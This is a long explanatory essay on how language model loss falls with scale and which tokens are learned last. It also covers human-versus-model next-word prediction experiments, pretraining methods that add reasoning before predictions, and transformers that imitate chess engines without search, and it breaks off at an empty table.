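Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a smooth scaling curve is the sum of many sudden improvements. In their *quantization model*, prediction depends on many separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most often useful skills first. If the share of tokens that need the r-th skill in this order is proportional to 1/r¹⁺ᵅ, a network with the first n skills fails on a share of tokens roughly proportional to 1/nᵅ. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this share has the same form as the term A/Nᵃ in the scaling law.

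They tested the idea on a collection of sparse parity problems, some much more common in the data than others. The loss on each problem drops abruptly, but the average loss falls smoothly. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) gives a similar explanation for real data, which it describes as full of ever rarer features.

In 2024 Zhenghao Lin and colleagues followed individual tokens of real text through training and found that the loss does not fall evenly across them. The model learns to predict some tokens better, while its loss on others mostly reflects noise. They then trained a model called Rho-1 mainly on tokens where a reference model had a clearly lower loss than Rho-1 did, because Rho-1 still had something to learn from those tokens.

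Wang and colleagues did the most detailed study of this kind. It covers more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. For each token in a fixed test set, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss during training. The loss typically stayed at a high level, dropped fairly quickly and then stayed at a lower level. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, and the distribution of those times was enough to reproduce the slope of the overall loss curve.

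The order in which the drops came bears directly on hard inference:

- Tokens from books, papers and general web pages came first on average, then mathematics and factual knowledge, and finally question answering, explicit reasoning and code.
- Frequent tokens came before rare ones.
- Tokens that the model could predict from a few preceding words came before tokens that required a long context, and the latest group needed more than 256 tokens of context.

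Wang and colleagues also used these times to give more weight to training texts with many tokens that were about to improve. When they did, the loss on the test text fell 11 percent faster.

These results fit the idea that better models use more distant evidence, but using that evidence lowers the average loss only a little. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that the entropy of the next token falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens the predictor can see, so each further token of context helps less than the one before. A clue 50,000 words back could reveal the murderer's name and still barely change the average loss.

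The average loss can also hide changes that matter for what a model can do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found that using the losses on individual tokens as well as the average improves forecasts of a model's accuracy on other tasks.

### Whether the last bits are the deepest

Gwern sums up the view that low loss requires understanding with the slogan "The last bits are deepest." The essay traces what a model learns as its loss per character falls. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 8 bits, and one that has learned how often each letter occurs has a loss of about 5. Learning spelling and common words lowers the loss to 3 or 4 bits. Around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Further reductions in loss are much smaller, but the mistakes they remove are often glaring.

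Gwern gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that can't connect the name with the pronoun, and so gives "he" and "she" equal odds, loses one extra bit on this sentence, or 0.014 bits per character over its 73 characters. Losing track of whether somebody is alive or dead adds far less to the average loss, because it rarely matters. Gwern concludes that understanding causality, common sense and the ability to follow other people's schemes all lie within the small remaining gap between models and people.

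Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* likewise suggests that small reductions in loss could be disproportionately valuable, because the last few tokens a model gets wrong may be the important ones.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to trivia. A model that can't tell whether a minor politician was born in 1931 or 1932 also loses one bit, and log loss rewards learning the date as much as it rewards making the inference. *The Scaling Hypothesis* raises the objection that a model might keep absorbing facts and surface details without ever getting to reasoning. Gwern replies that GPT-3 had acquired new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples. This shows that the loss GPT-3 removed wasn't all trivia, but it doesn't show what the remaining loss consists of.

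In the quantization model, a network learns the rarest skills last, but these need not be deep. Wang and colleagues suggest why rarity and depth might go together. Language builds complex patterns out of simpler ones, so there are many more possible complex patterns, and each occurs less often. The rarest patterns would then include many of the deepest. They present this as a simplified account, and their measurements only partly support it. Reasoning and long contexts come late, but so do rare words, where one would expect to find trivia.

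*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open models, and found that frequent words made up about 48 percent of the total loss for the model with 160 million parameters, but almost 70 percent for those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. This suggests that the remaining loss does not come mostly from obscure names. However, a frequent word can be hard to predict for different reasons. The word "not" may depend on whether a proof works, or only on whether the author preferred "not certain" to "uncertain". Better inference helps with the proof, but the choice of phrasing may be entropy that no predictor can remove.

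So Gwern's claim holds in only one direction. A predictor can't get close to the entropy of human writing without making the hard inferences the writing allows, but it can lower its loss for a long time by other means. The evidence on the order of learning comes from fairly small models. It shows that training on prediction teaches them some reasoning and long-range connections, but it doesn't show what the largest models learn last.

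## People and models compared at guessing the next word

Scaling curves compare models only with one another. To compare models with people, researchers have to get people to do the models' training task. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so every experiment needs a way to convert simpler answers into a score in bits.

### Guessing and betting

The oldest method is a game that Shannon described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). The player reads part of a text and guesses the next symbol, which is one of the 26 letters or a space. After a wrong guess the player tries again, and the experimenter notes how many guesses each symbol took. Shannon used a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and a player who could see the preceding 100 letters guessed right on the first try 80 times out of 100.

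Shannon converted guesses into bits by imagining that the player has an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. The twin could rebuild the whole text from only the number of guesses the player needed for each letter. These numbers therefore contain as much information as the text, and their frequencies set an upper bound on the text's entropy.

Guess counts don't determine the entropy of text exactly. Suppose a player needs one guess for 80 percent of the letters and two for the rest. If every letter has an 80 percent favorite and one alternative, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. But if 60 percent of the letters are certain and the other 40 percent are even bets between two candidates, the player would get half of the even bets right on the first guess. The guess counts would be the same, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits per letter. Shannon's upper bound corresponds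 to the first kind of case and his lower bound to the second. With 100 letters of context, his lower bound was 0.6 bits per letter and his upper bound was 1.3.

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King removed this ambiguity by having players bet. A player divides all their capital among the 27 symbols and gets back 27 times whatever was on the right one. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives the resulting estimate for a player who starts with a capital of 1 and has Sₙ after n letters:

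bits per letter = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

The share of capital a player bets on each symbol acts as a probability, so the player's average log loss can be calculated from how much the capital grows. Spreading the money evenly leaves the capital unchanged, which is a log loss of 4.75 bits per letter. Always putting half on the right letter multiplies the capital by 13.5 each time, which is a log loss of 1 bit. Cover and King's players bet on 75 characters from the same Jefferson biography, and their average return corresponds to a log loss of 1.34 bits per letter. At that rate, one dollar becomes about 10⁷⁷ dollars by the end of the passage.

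Kontoyiannis (1997) reports in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* that individual players scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits, and that combining their bets gave between 1.25 and 1.35. The best computer programs of the time needed 1.46 bits or more, though on other texts. Kontoyiannis attributed people's much better performance to their ability to understand what they read and follow a plot over hundreds of pages. Cover had suggested that a computer able to compress text as well as the best human should count as understanding it.

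But a 75-character passage is a small sample. When Kontoyiannis applied his own statistical method to five sentences by Jane Austen, the estimates ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits.

### People against small language models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022, revised in 2024 after peer review), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues made the first direct comparison on ordinary web text. An earlier claim put perplexity at about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. The figure for people came from a study in which volunteers rated how human various sentences looked. The researchers in that study fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak models and extended it far beyond the data. Shlegeris and colleagues did not trust this figure, so they built two games instead.

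In the first game, 60 people guessed the next token of a text, then saw the right answer before guessing the next one. They were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They got 29 percent of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26 and 32 percent.

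Part of the gap came from the tokens, because few people know where a model's vocabulary splits a word. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62 percent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because people no longer had to guess strange fragments, or because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

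Another difference is that models are trained to estimate the probability of each possible next token, while a person playing Shannon's game only has to pick the likeliest one. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this objection to treating the game as language modeling. The second game tried to measure people's probabilities indirectly. Its 54 players saw the start of a text and two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small, and said how likely each was to be the real one.

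Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. Suppose only three tokens are possible and the real one is "hay". If a player considers "bales" half as likely as "hay" and "fever" a quarter as likely, the player's implied probability for "hay" is 1/(1 + ½ + ¼), or 57 percent. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require far too many comparisons. Sampling the alternatives from GPT-2 small focuses the comparisons on plausible tokens, and the calculation then corrects for how often GPT-2 small produces each one.

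This let players exploit the fact that a model had written one of the candidates. If a player thought GPT-2 small wrote exactly as people do, they would answer 50 percent every time. Shlegeris and colleagues weighted the scores so that the best strategy was to ignore where the alternatives came from, but some players found the scoring hard to understand.

People had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, but this result is weaker than the first one because the 1,640 answers covered only 120 places in the texts and the calculation assumes that all players share the same probabilities. Players also had only eleven answers to choose from, between 1 and 99 percent, so Shlegeris and colleagues rounded the models' answers in the same way to keep the comparison fair. Coarser rounding made the models do much worse but hardly changed the people's results. A good deal of the models' advantage therefore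 came from fine distinctions between probabilities, which the players apparently weren't making.

### Whether the comparison was fair

One reader of the first version pointed out that when people call a Go program superhuman, they are comparing it with the best players from a large population, who have trained for years, and that nobody has trained that long at guessing tokens. The reply was that the best people would probably still lose to GPT-3, though perhaps not to GPT-2. This is a guess, but the flat scores of the seven most practiced players give it some support.

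Another reader thought the conditions were unfair because a person has to read a screen, choose consciously and type, while the experimenters take the probabilities directly from the model, which could not play the game on the website at all. On this view, the brain may predict words much better than a person can report, and only detailed brain recordings could show how well. Somebody else replied that a calculator is better than people at arithmetic even though it doesn't have to read the sum off a page. That is a good answer if the question is who would get the lower loss, but not if it is what human brains can work out about a text.

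A third reader said that the games measured the wrong thing. If engineers train a robot to play tennis by imitating people, it reaches human level when it plays as well as a person, not when it can predict a player's next muscle movement. A language model would likewise reach human level when judges can't tell its writing from a person's. Shlegeris and colleagues replied that they wanted to compare people and models on the measure that models train on, and that the result was interesting because the two measures differ. Another commenter added that if the standard is text as people write it, people meet it perfectly by definition, and no system could do better.

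After peer review, Roger wrote that the original results were slightly overstated and that he had become less sure about GPT-2 small. He remained confident that people are much worse at guessing the next word than even the smallest base models in practical use, which have somewhat over a billion parameters.

### A newer test in Ukrainian

In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) repeated Shannon's game with 184 volunteers and then tested language models on the same sentences. The sentences came from news articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. The volunteers and the models all started with 70 characters of context.

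The volunteers varied a lot in how hard they tried, and the result depends heavily on whose sessions count. These are the upper bounds for people, after the removal of suspiciously good and suspiciously bad sessions, next to the losses of two models:

| Predictor | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| People, all remaining sessions | 1.83 |
| People, best 50 percent | 1.38 |
| People, best 35 percent | 1.20 |
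| People, best 20 percent | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.72 |

Lavreniuk and colleagues chose 1.20 bits as their main figure, close to the 1.22 that a 2019 study found for English. The larger model did better than even the best fifth of sessions. But the figures for models and people don't measure quite the same thing. The models could match their odds to their confidence, while the upper bound for people gives every first guess the same odds, however confident the guesser was. The lower bound for people was 0.60 bits, so the published bounds don't rule out that volunteers would have matched the model if they could have stated their confidence.

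### Longer contexts

Most of these tests give people very little to read. Lavreniuk and colleagues used single sentences, and the openings in the perplexity game were at most 120 tokens long. Kontoyiannis thought people's great strength was following a long text, and short extracts give them little chance to do that.

Language models can replace Shannon's human guessers over much longer stretches of text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how four models' losses fall as they see more of a text. With 100 characters of context, the losses on web text were within Shannon's bounds. They were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, although Shannon had inferred that the entropy levels off at about 100. The losses seemed to level off only for poetry, which was also harder to predict.

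Each of these losses is an upper limit on the entropy at that context length, apart from sampling error. The steady fall shows that distant text contains information about the next word and that models use some of it, but not that they use it as a reader would. Scheibner and colleagues note that the extra context might only help a model identify the kind of text, and therefore which words are likely. Nobody has measured how much people's predictions improve over the same distances.

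### Evidence from reading times

People read expected words faster than unexpected ones, so the time they spend on a word gives some indication of how predictable they found it, without their having to type a guess. Psycholinguists compare these times with a model's *surprisal*, their name for the log loss on a single word.

In older studies, models that predicted text better also predicted people's reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for 17 newer models with up to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and from the eye movements of ten people who read newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted these times from simple facts such as word length, then measured how much adding a model's surprisal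 improved the predictions. In each of the three model families, the larger the model, the less its surprisal helped.

The mismatch was greatest on nouns and adjectives, especially names, where readers slowed down more than the large models' surprisal implied. On these groups of words, the largest model's surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's. Oh and Schuler concluded that the larger models had learned to predict such words in a way that people can't. They also mention that names take longer to read because they call up associations, so slow reading doesn't always mean the word was a surprise.

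Later work mostly agrees. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models match human reading times best after about two billion training tokens, a tiny fraction of what developers now use. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the fit gets worse as models predict text better, whether the improvement comes from more parameters or more data. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding to brain scans. But *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) found that GPT-2 Medium matched reading times consistently better than GPT-2 Small in OneStop, a 2025 dataset with more readers than the others the paper examined.

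*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the mismatch between human and model predictions to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is therefore much more likely than most readers to predict "Tupelo". Models also have nearly perfect access to everything earlier in the text. When a passage repeats, they give its words probabilities close to 1, which people can't do.

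Oh and Linzen call the evidence for this explanation observational and preliminary, because nobody had tested what each reader knew or remembered. The part about short-term memory is less certain. Some studies found that models match readers better when given less of the preceding text, but *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* found that a longer context generally improved the match.

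### Where the models' advantage comes from

GPT-2's writing rambles and contradicts itself, and most adults write far better. Yet models of its generation are about as good as people, or better, at predicting what somebody else will write. So a better writer isn't necessarily a better predictor, or vice versa. One reason, Shlegeris and colleagues explain, is that a predictor gains from details no reader would care about, such as whether a website writes "percent" or "%".

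Yudkowsky claims that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. If human level means the log loss that people achieve, language models passed it years ago, at a size that now seems tiny, and training kept lowering their loss. But they passed it without anything like superhuman reasoning, which fits Christiano's suspicion that GPT-4's loss was much easier to achieve than human performance at human tasks.

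Knowing how common words are improves prediction a surprising amount. Suppose the next word is a rare surname with a true chance of one in ten thousand, and a person treats it as one in a million. The mistake adds 6.6 bits to the person's prediction loss, more than twice what a predictor saves by picking the murderer out of six equally likely suspects. Rare names also come up far more often than murderers are revealed. People have little sense of such small probabilities, and asking a crowd hardly helps. In the *cloze task*, volunteers fill in the next word of a sentence, and the share who choose a word serves as its probability. Forty volunteers are too few to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that models' probabilities predict reading effort better than cloze answers do, partly because cloze answers are this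 coarse and partly because models give better probabilities for rare words.

Models are also good at matching their uncertainty to their accuracy. In three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested, the average uncertainty in the predictions was close to the average loss on the real text once the context was long. This calibration, together with the facts a model has learned from trillions of words, could let it predict the next word much better than people do without making any inference that they can't.

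None of these experiments gave separate scores for how well people and models predicted the words that depend on a hard inference. The closest comparison is on LAMBADA, a test in which guessing the missing word requires a broad understanding of the passage. OpenAI once put people's perplexity on it at about 1 to 2, against 3 for GPT-3, which would make people the better predictors. But OpenAI gave no source for the human figure, and Shlegeris and colleagues think it was an educated guess.

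## Predicting conclusions, proofs and expert moves without seeing the reasoning

Researchers can find the words that depend on a hard inference by letting a model reason before it predicts and checking which words it then predicts more accurately. Many of these words are conclusions. A mathematician may try five approaches and publish only the one that worked, and a chess player writes down a move but not the variations that led to it. The predictor has to reconstruct the missing reasoning or reach the same conclusion another way.

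### Summing over unstated reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, give the example of a mathematical text in which the token "890" is correct and valuable but hard to learn, because it depends on several steps of algebra. (This is a different team from the one that timed when models learn individual tokens.) A well-known competition problem fits the description. It asks for the largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100. A book might print only the problem and the last line, "n = 890", and leave out the steps in between:

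1. n³ + 100 = (n + 10)(n² − 10n + 100) − 900.
2. So n + 10 divides n³ + 100 only if it also divides 900.
3. The largest number that divides 900 is 900 itself, so n + 10 = 900.

The problem determines the answer, so an ideal predictor would have zero loss on "890" if the author is reliable. A predictor given only that the answer is a whole number below 1,000 has a loss of about 10 bits.

In principle, a predictor can find the right probability by considering every line of reasoning that the author might have followed. Write c for the text so far, x for the conclusion and z for a line of reasoning. Then

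P(x | c) = Σ P(z | c) × P(x | c, z)

where the sum runs over all possible z. Suppose a predictor gives the correct line of reasoning a probability of one half, and expects "890" with 95 percent probability if the author followed it. If the author followed some other line, the predictor gives "890" one chance in a thousand. The total is about 0.476, for a loss of 1.07 bits.

A predictor that works through just one line of reasoning and assigns high probability to the result does much worse. Half the time it loses 0.07 bits and half the time it loses 10, so its average loss is about 5 bits. The predictor that picked one of the two loaded coins at random had the same kind of loss. But the number of possible lines of reasoning grows exponentially with their length, so no real predictor can add them all up. It can sample a few of them or find a shortcut.

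This problem has a shortcut. If n + b has to divide n³ + a, and b³ is much larger than a, the answer is b³ − a − b. A network that has learned this formula needs only a few multiplications and subtractions. Researchers call this *amortized inference*: the network learns during training to map evidence directly to an answer, so it doesn't have to search when given a question. A network could also have memorized that the answer to this famous problem is 890. Changing the 10 to a 9 would reveal memorization, because the correct answer becomes 620.

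### Quiet-STaR

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained a model to write private reasoning before predicting ordinary web text. They started from the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it like this:

1. After every token of a text, the model writes several short thoughts, each between two special markers.
2. It predicts the next few real tokens both with and without the thought. A small additional network decides how much weight each prediction gets.
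3. Each thought earns a reward equal to the log probability that the combined prediction gives to the real tokens, minus the average for all the thoughts written at that point.
4. Training makes the thoughts with above-average rewards more likely.

The model also trains on the ordinary log loss. Its training includes no examples of good thoughts, so it learns which thoughts to write only from whether they make the real text easier to predict.

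Most of the training used OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. Afterwards, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on a test of common sense, although it had not trained on either. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on C4, a more general collection of web text, raised accuracy less, to 8.1 and 42.6 percent.

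The thoughts hardly improved the average prediction. Nearly all the benefit came on difficult tokens, as one would expect if few tokens require hard inference. When Zelikman and colleagues inspected an example, the thoughts seemed most useful for recalling relevant information, such as the name of a theorem that applies or the start of the next step in a proof. In a passage about magnesium nitride, the model generated the chemical equation, which helped it predict that the compound is made by heating magnesium.

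Zelikman and colleagues point out that thoughts would not improve an optimal predictor. The model writes a thought from the text it has already read, so the thought adds no evidence. If the thought lowers the loss, it does so by reducing the divergence, so the model's direct predictions must have missed something the text already implied.

*Quiet-STaR* uses a lot of compute because the model writes many tokens for each one it predicts. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes a way to remove this extra computation by training in stages. The last stage uses reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary prediction without thoughts. In effect, this training is meant to turn written reasoning into amortized inference.

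### Reconstructing the reasoning in hindsight

Explaining a conclusion is easier than reaching it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, used this to add missing reasoning to training text. They describe web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process, and treat the writer's thoughts as a hidden variable.

The researchers divided mathematical web pages into short passages. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each passage with the text before it, and asked for the background knowledge and steps that led from the earlier text to the passage. Then they trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the passages together with these explanations. Half the time the explanation came before the passage, which taught the model to reason towards a conclusion. The rest of the time it came after, which taught the model to reconstruct the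 reasoning.

All the models in this comparison trained on a budget of 8 billion tokens, counting repeats. MATH is a set of competition problems, and the scores are percentages:

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Web text with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

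Some of the gain must come from GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so its strength can't fully explain why the thoughts worked better.

Ruan and colleagues also had TinyLlama write its own thoughts, after a first round of training on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage, the model sampled four thoughts and gave each one the weight

w = P(thought and passage) / Q(thought | passage)

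P is the probability of the thought and the passage together, given only the earlier text. Q is the probability that the model writes this thought after seeing the passage. A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible in advance and makes the passage likely. Averaging the weights estimates the sum over all lines of reasoning without listing them. The model then picked one of the four thoughts, with probability proportional to its weight, and the next version trained on the result. Performance rose over at least three rounds, on MATH and on a measure of how well the model predicted new text.

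This shortcut requires seeing the conclusion, which a model can do during training but not when it predicts. Reconstructed thoughts may therefore improve a model's reasoning more than its predictions. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) notes that Ruan and colleagues did not get a lower loss on mathematical web text. In its own experiments, however, inserting thoughts into documents gave a lower loss than training on paraphrases.

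*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* uses a simpler method, in which an existing model reads a whole document and adds an expert's thoughts at the end. Wang and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on ordinary text scored 19.2 percent on GSM8K, and the model trained on text with added thoughts scored 50.1 percent, although its training data included about a third as many documents. The added thoughts tended to be longest in fields such as mathematics and physics.

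This is strong evidence that models learn more from text that spells out its reasoning, but much weaker evidence about predicting text that leaves the reasoning out. The thoughts come after the document, so they can't help the model predict the document's own tokens, and another model that can already reason wrote them.

### Rewarding thoughts that improve a prediction

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) returned to rewarding a model for its own reasoning. At a chosen point in a text, the model writes eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess at what comes next. A guess earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and 0 otherwise.

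They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. They skipped tokens that a smaller model found easy. These are the percentages of correct guesses on solutions held back for testing:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
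| Reasoning first, before this training | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning first, after this training | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Even the "easy" tokens here are ones the model was unsure about. The gain over direct prediction was roughly 3 to 4 percentage points in each group, a larger relative gain on the hard tokens (16 percent) than on the easy ones (8 percent). The low scores in the second row show that a model that can solve mathematics problems can't necessarily use reasoning to guess somebody else's next word.

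However, the direct predictions came from a model without the extra training on OmniMATH, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with how these solutions are written. The model also only has to pick the most likely continuation, as in Shannon's guessing game, and its reward doesn't depend on the probabilities it assigns. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls a reward for matching the actual continuation a pseudo-reward, because a text usually has several valid continuations.

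Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that depends on probabilities:

reward = log P(next token | text, thought) − log P₀(next token | text)

P₀ comes from a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model, which predicts the token without generating a thought first. If a thought raises the probability of the real token from 10 to 40 percent, its reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it makes the real token less likely, its reward is negative. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward for single thoughts is never greater than the improvement from averaging the predictions over all thoughts. In the example of the missing proof, single thoughts lost 5 bits on average, while the averaged prediction lost about 1.

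They applied this to one random token per document, starting with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0 percent, compared with 30.9 percent after ordinary pretraining on the same text. Writing thoughts takes a lot of computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared methods at equal computation. In this comparison, which averaged the tests differently, ordinary pretraining on 6 billion tokens gave 38.0 percent, while their method gave 43.4 percent with 170 million. Their method also beat reinforcement pre-training at equal computation, by 42.9 to 35.7 percent.

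These are test scores, so they don't show which tokens of ordinary text became easier to predict. A larger model, which had already been trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, went from 42.8 to 61.3 percent after 250 million more. That is too little text to have added that much knowledge, so the training probably taught the model to use what it had already learned.

Later methods vary what the model predicts and where it reasons. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment of a text instead of the next token. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model first inserts thoughts into the training text. *LoopRPT* (2026) moves the reasoning into the network's hidden values, which pass repeatedly through the same layers before each prediction, so the model doesn't need to write out its thoughts.

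### What else could explain the gains

These experiments show that extra reasoning helps a model predict some tokens, but not that the model does the same reasoning internally when it predicts without thoughts. If anything, a large gain suggests that it doesn't, since a model that had already worked out the answer would have nothing to gain. A small gain is ambiguous, because the token may not require inference or the model may have a shortcut.

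Writing anything gives a network more steps of computation, so the content of the thoughts may not matter. Zelikman and colleagues compared their results with earlier work on *pause tokens*, which give a model an extra step but no words. Pauses raised accuracy on the common-sense test only from 26.9 to 28.8 percent and lowered GSM8K scores, so the words seem to help. But *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) cites evidence that transformers can learn to use meaningless filler tokens in place of written reasoning.

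Thoughts in hidden values need the same check. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites studies of two earlier methods in which removing the thoughts hardly changed accuracy. Swapping in thoughts about a different question also made little difference for one method. Removing the thoughts did reduce accuracy in the paper's own method.

A thought may also just retrieve something the model has memorized. Recalling a theorem's name is useful, but it isn't the same as proving anything. The magnesium example is probably retrieval.

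Finally, the model may be guessing from style. In a sample from *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, the model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as words that usually follow "we can go over some", which is a sensible judgment about how textbooks are written. *Quiet-STaR* has a similar case, in which the real text says that one half of a proof tends to be "trickiest for students". Just before that phrase, the model generated the thought that this half is "the more difficult". The thought made the next words easier to predict because it was a similar phrase, and the model didn't have to follow the proof.

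Better tests would change a premise so that the conclusion changes but the style doesn't, as with the 10 and the 9 in the divisibility problem. Ordinary text rarely contains such pairs. Chess allows a similar test, because nearly every game reaches new positions and a program can rate each move.

### Predicting a chess engine without searching

*LLMs and computation complexity*, a forum post replying to Yudkowsky, agrees that a perfect predictor of the internet would be superintelligent. But it argues that no language model could be such a predictor, because a language model does a fixed amount of work per token. For the same reason, the post says a model that writes only chess moves would have "no chance" against the best human player. Commenters replied that the fixed amount of work grows with the size of the network, so a larger network can solve larger problems in a single pass.

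In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how well one network could predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through many possible continuations, without seeing that search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute.

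Transformers with up to 270 million parameters were trained to predict Stockfish's estimates of each move's chance of winning. To play, the network scores each legal move in a single pass and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance, without examining the opponent's replies one by one. This is a clear case of amortized inference, because Stockfish did the searching beforehand.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, each of which requires the whole sequence of moves. Memorized positions can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.3 percent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. The forum post's claim of "no chance" now looks too confident, although this network trained on Stockfish's estimates and is not a language model.

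The network is still clearly weaker than the program it imitates. Against other programs on Lichess its rating was 2299, while the version of Stockfish that produced the training data had 2713. With that gap, Stockfish would expect to score more than 90 percent in a match. Ruoss and colleagues identified several weaknesses:

- Most of the losses to programs that they analyzed came from a single tactical blunder, which the opponent then exploited.
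- The network sees only the current position, so it can't tell when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw.
- In a completely won position, many moves have a predicted chance of winning near 100 percent. The network may then switch between winning plans without finishing any of them.

For the last two problems, they added rules from outside the network, one of which uses Stockfish when the top five moves all look winning. The published ratings include the effect of these rules.

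Strong players who studied the games described an aggressive style with many sacrifices, some of them unsound. Perhaps the network has learned which kinds of move usually work, and sometimes plays one without checking that it works in the current position. Playing strength alone can't show whether the network looks ahead internally.

Text usually contains only the expert's choice, not an evaluation of every alternative. Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks to predict only Stockfish's preferred move, which is closer to a language model's task. With the same number of training examples, these networks were about 250 rating points weaker than networks that predicted Stockfish's estimates. The estimate for a position contains more information than the name of the best move, so predicting an expert's moves may be an inefficient way to learn the judgment behind them.

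### Unfamiliar positions and the value of search

Fischer random chess keeps the rules but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorized openings help little. When Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on it, the network's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network of 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. From its training data they removed every position with more pieces of a kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. They then compared its choices with Stockfish's:

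| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90% | 2% | 14% |

The result in the second row is less bad than it looks, because several opening moves are often about equally good. The last row shows a more serious weakness. The network could still apply the rules for moving pieces on very strange boards, but its judgment of which moves were good did not carry over. By contrast, a program that searches can apply the same procedure to any position.

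Other experiments measure what search adds to a network that already judges positions well. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned from games against themselves, with and without search. *CHSM8* (2026) gives figures for a newer model called ChessLFM, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) for a network trained on limited hardware. The ratings come from different scales, so only the gain within each row is meaningful:

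| Program | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
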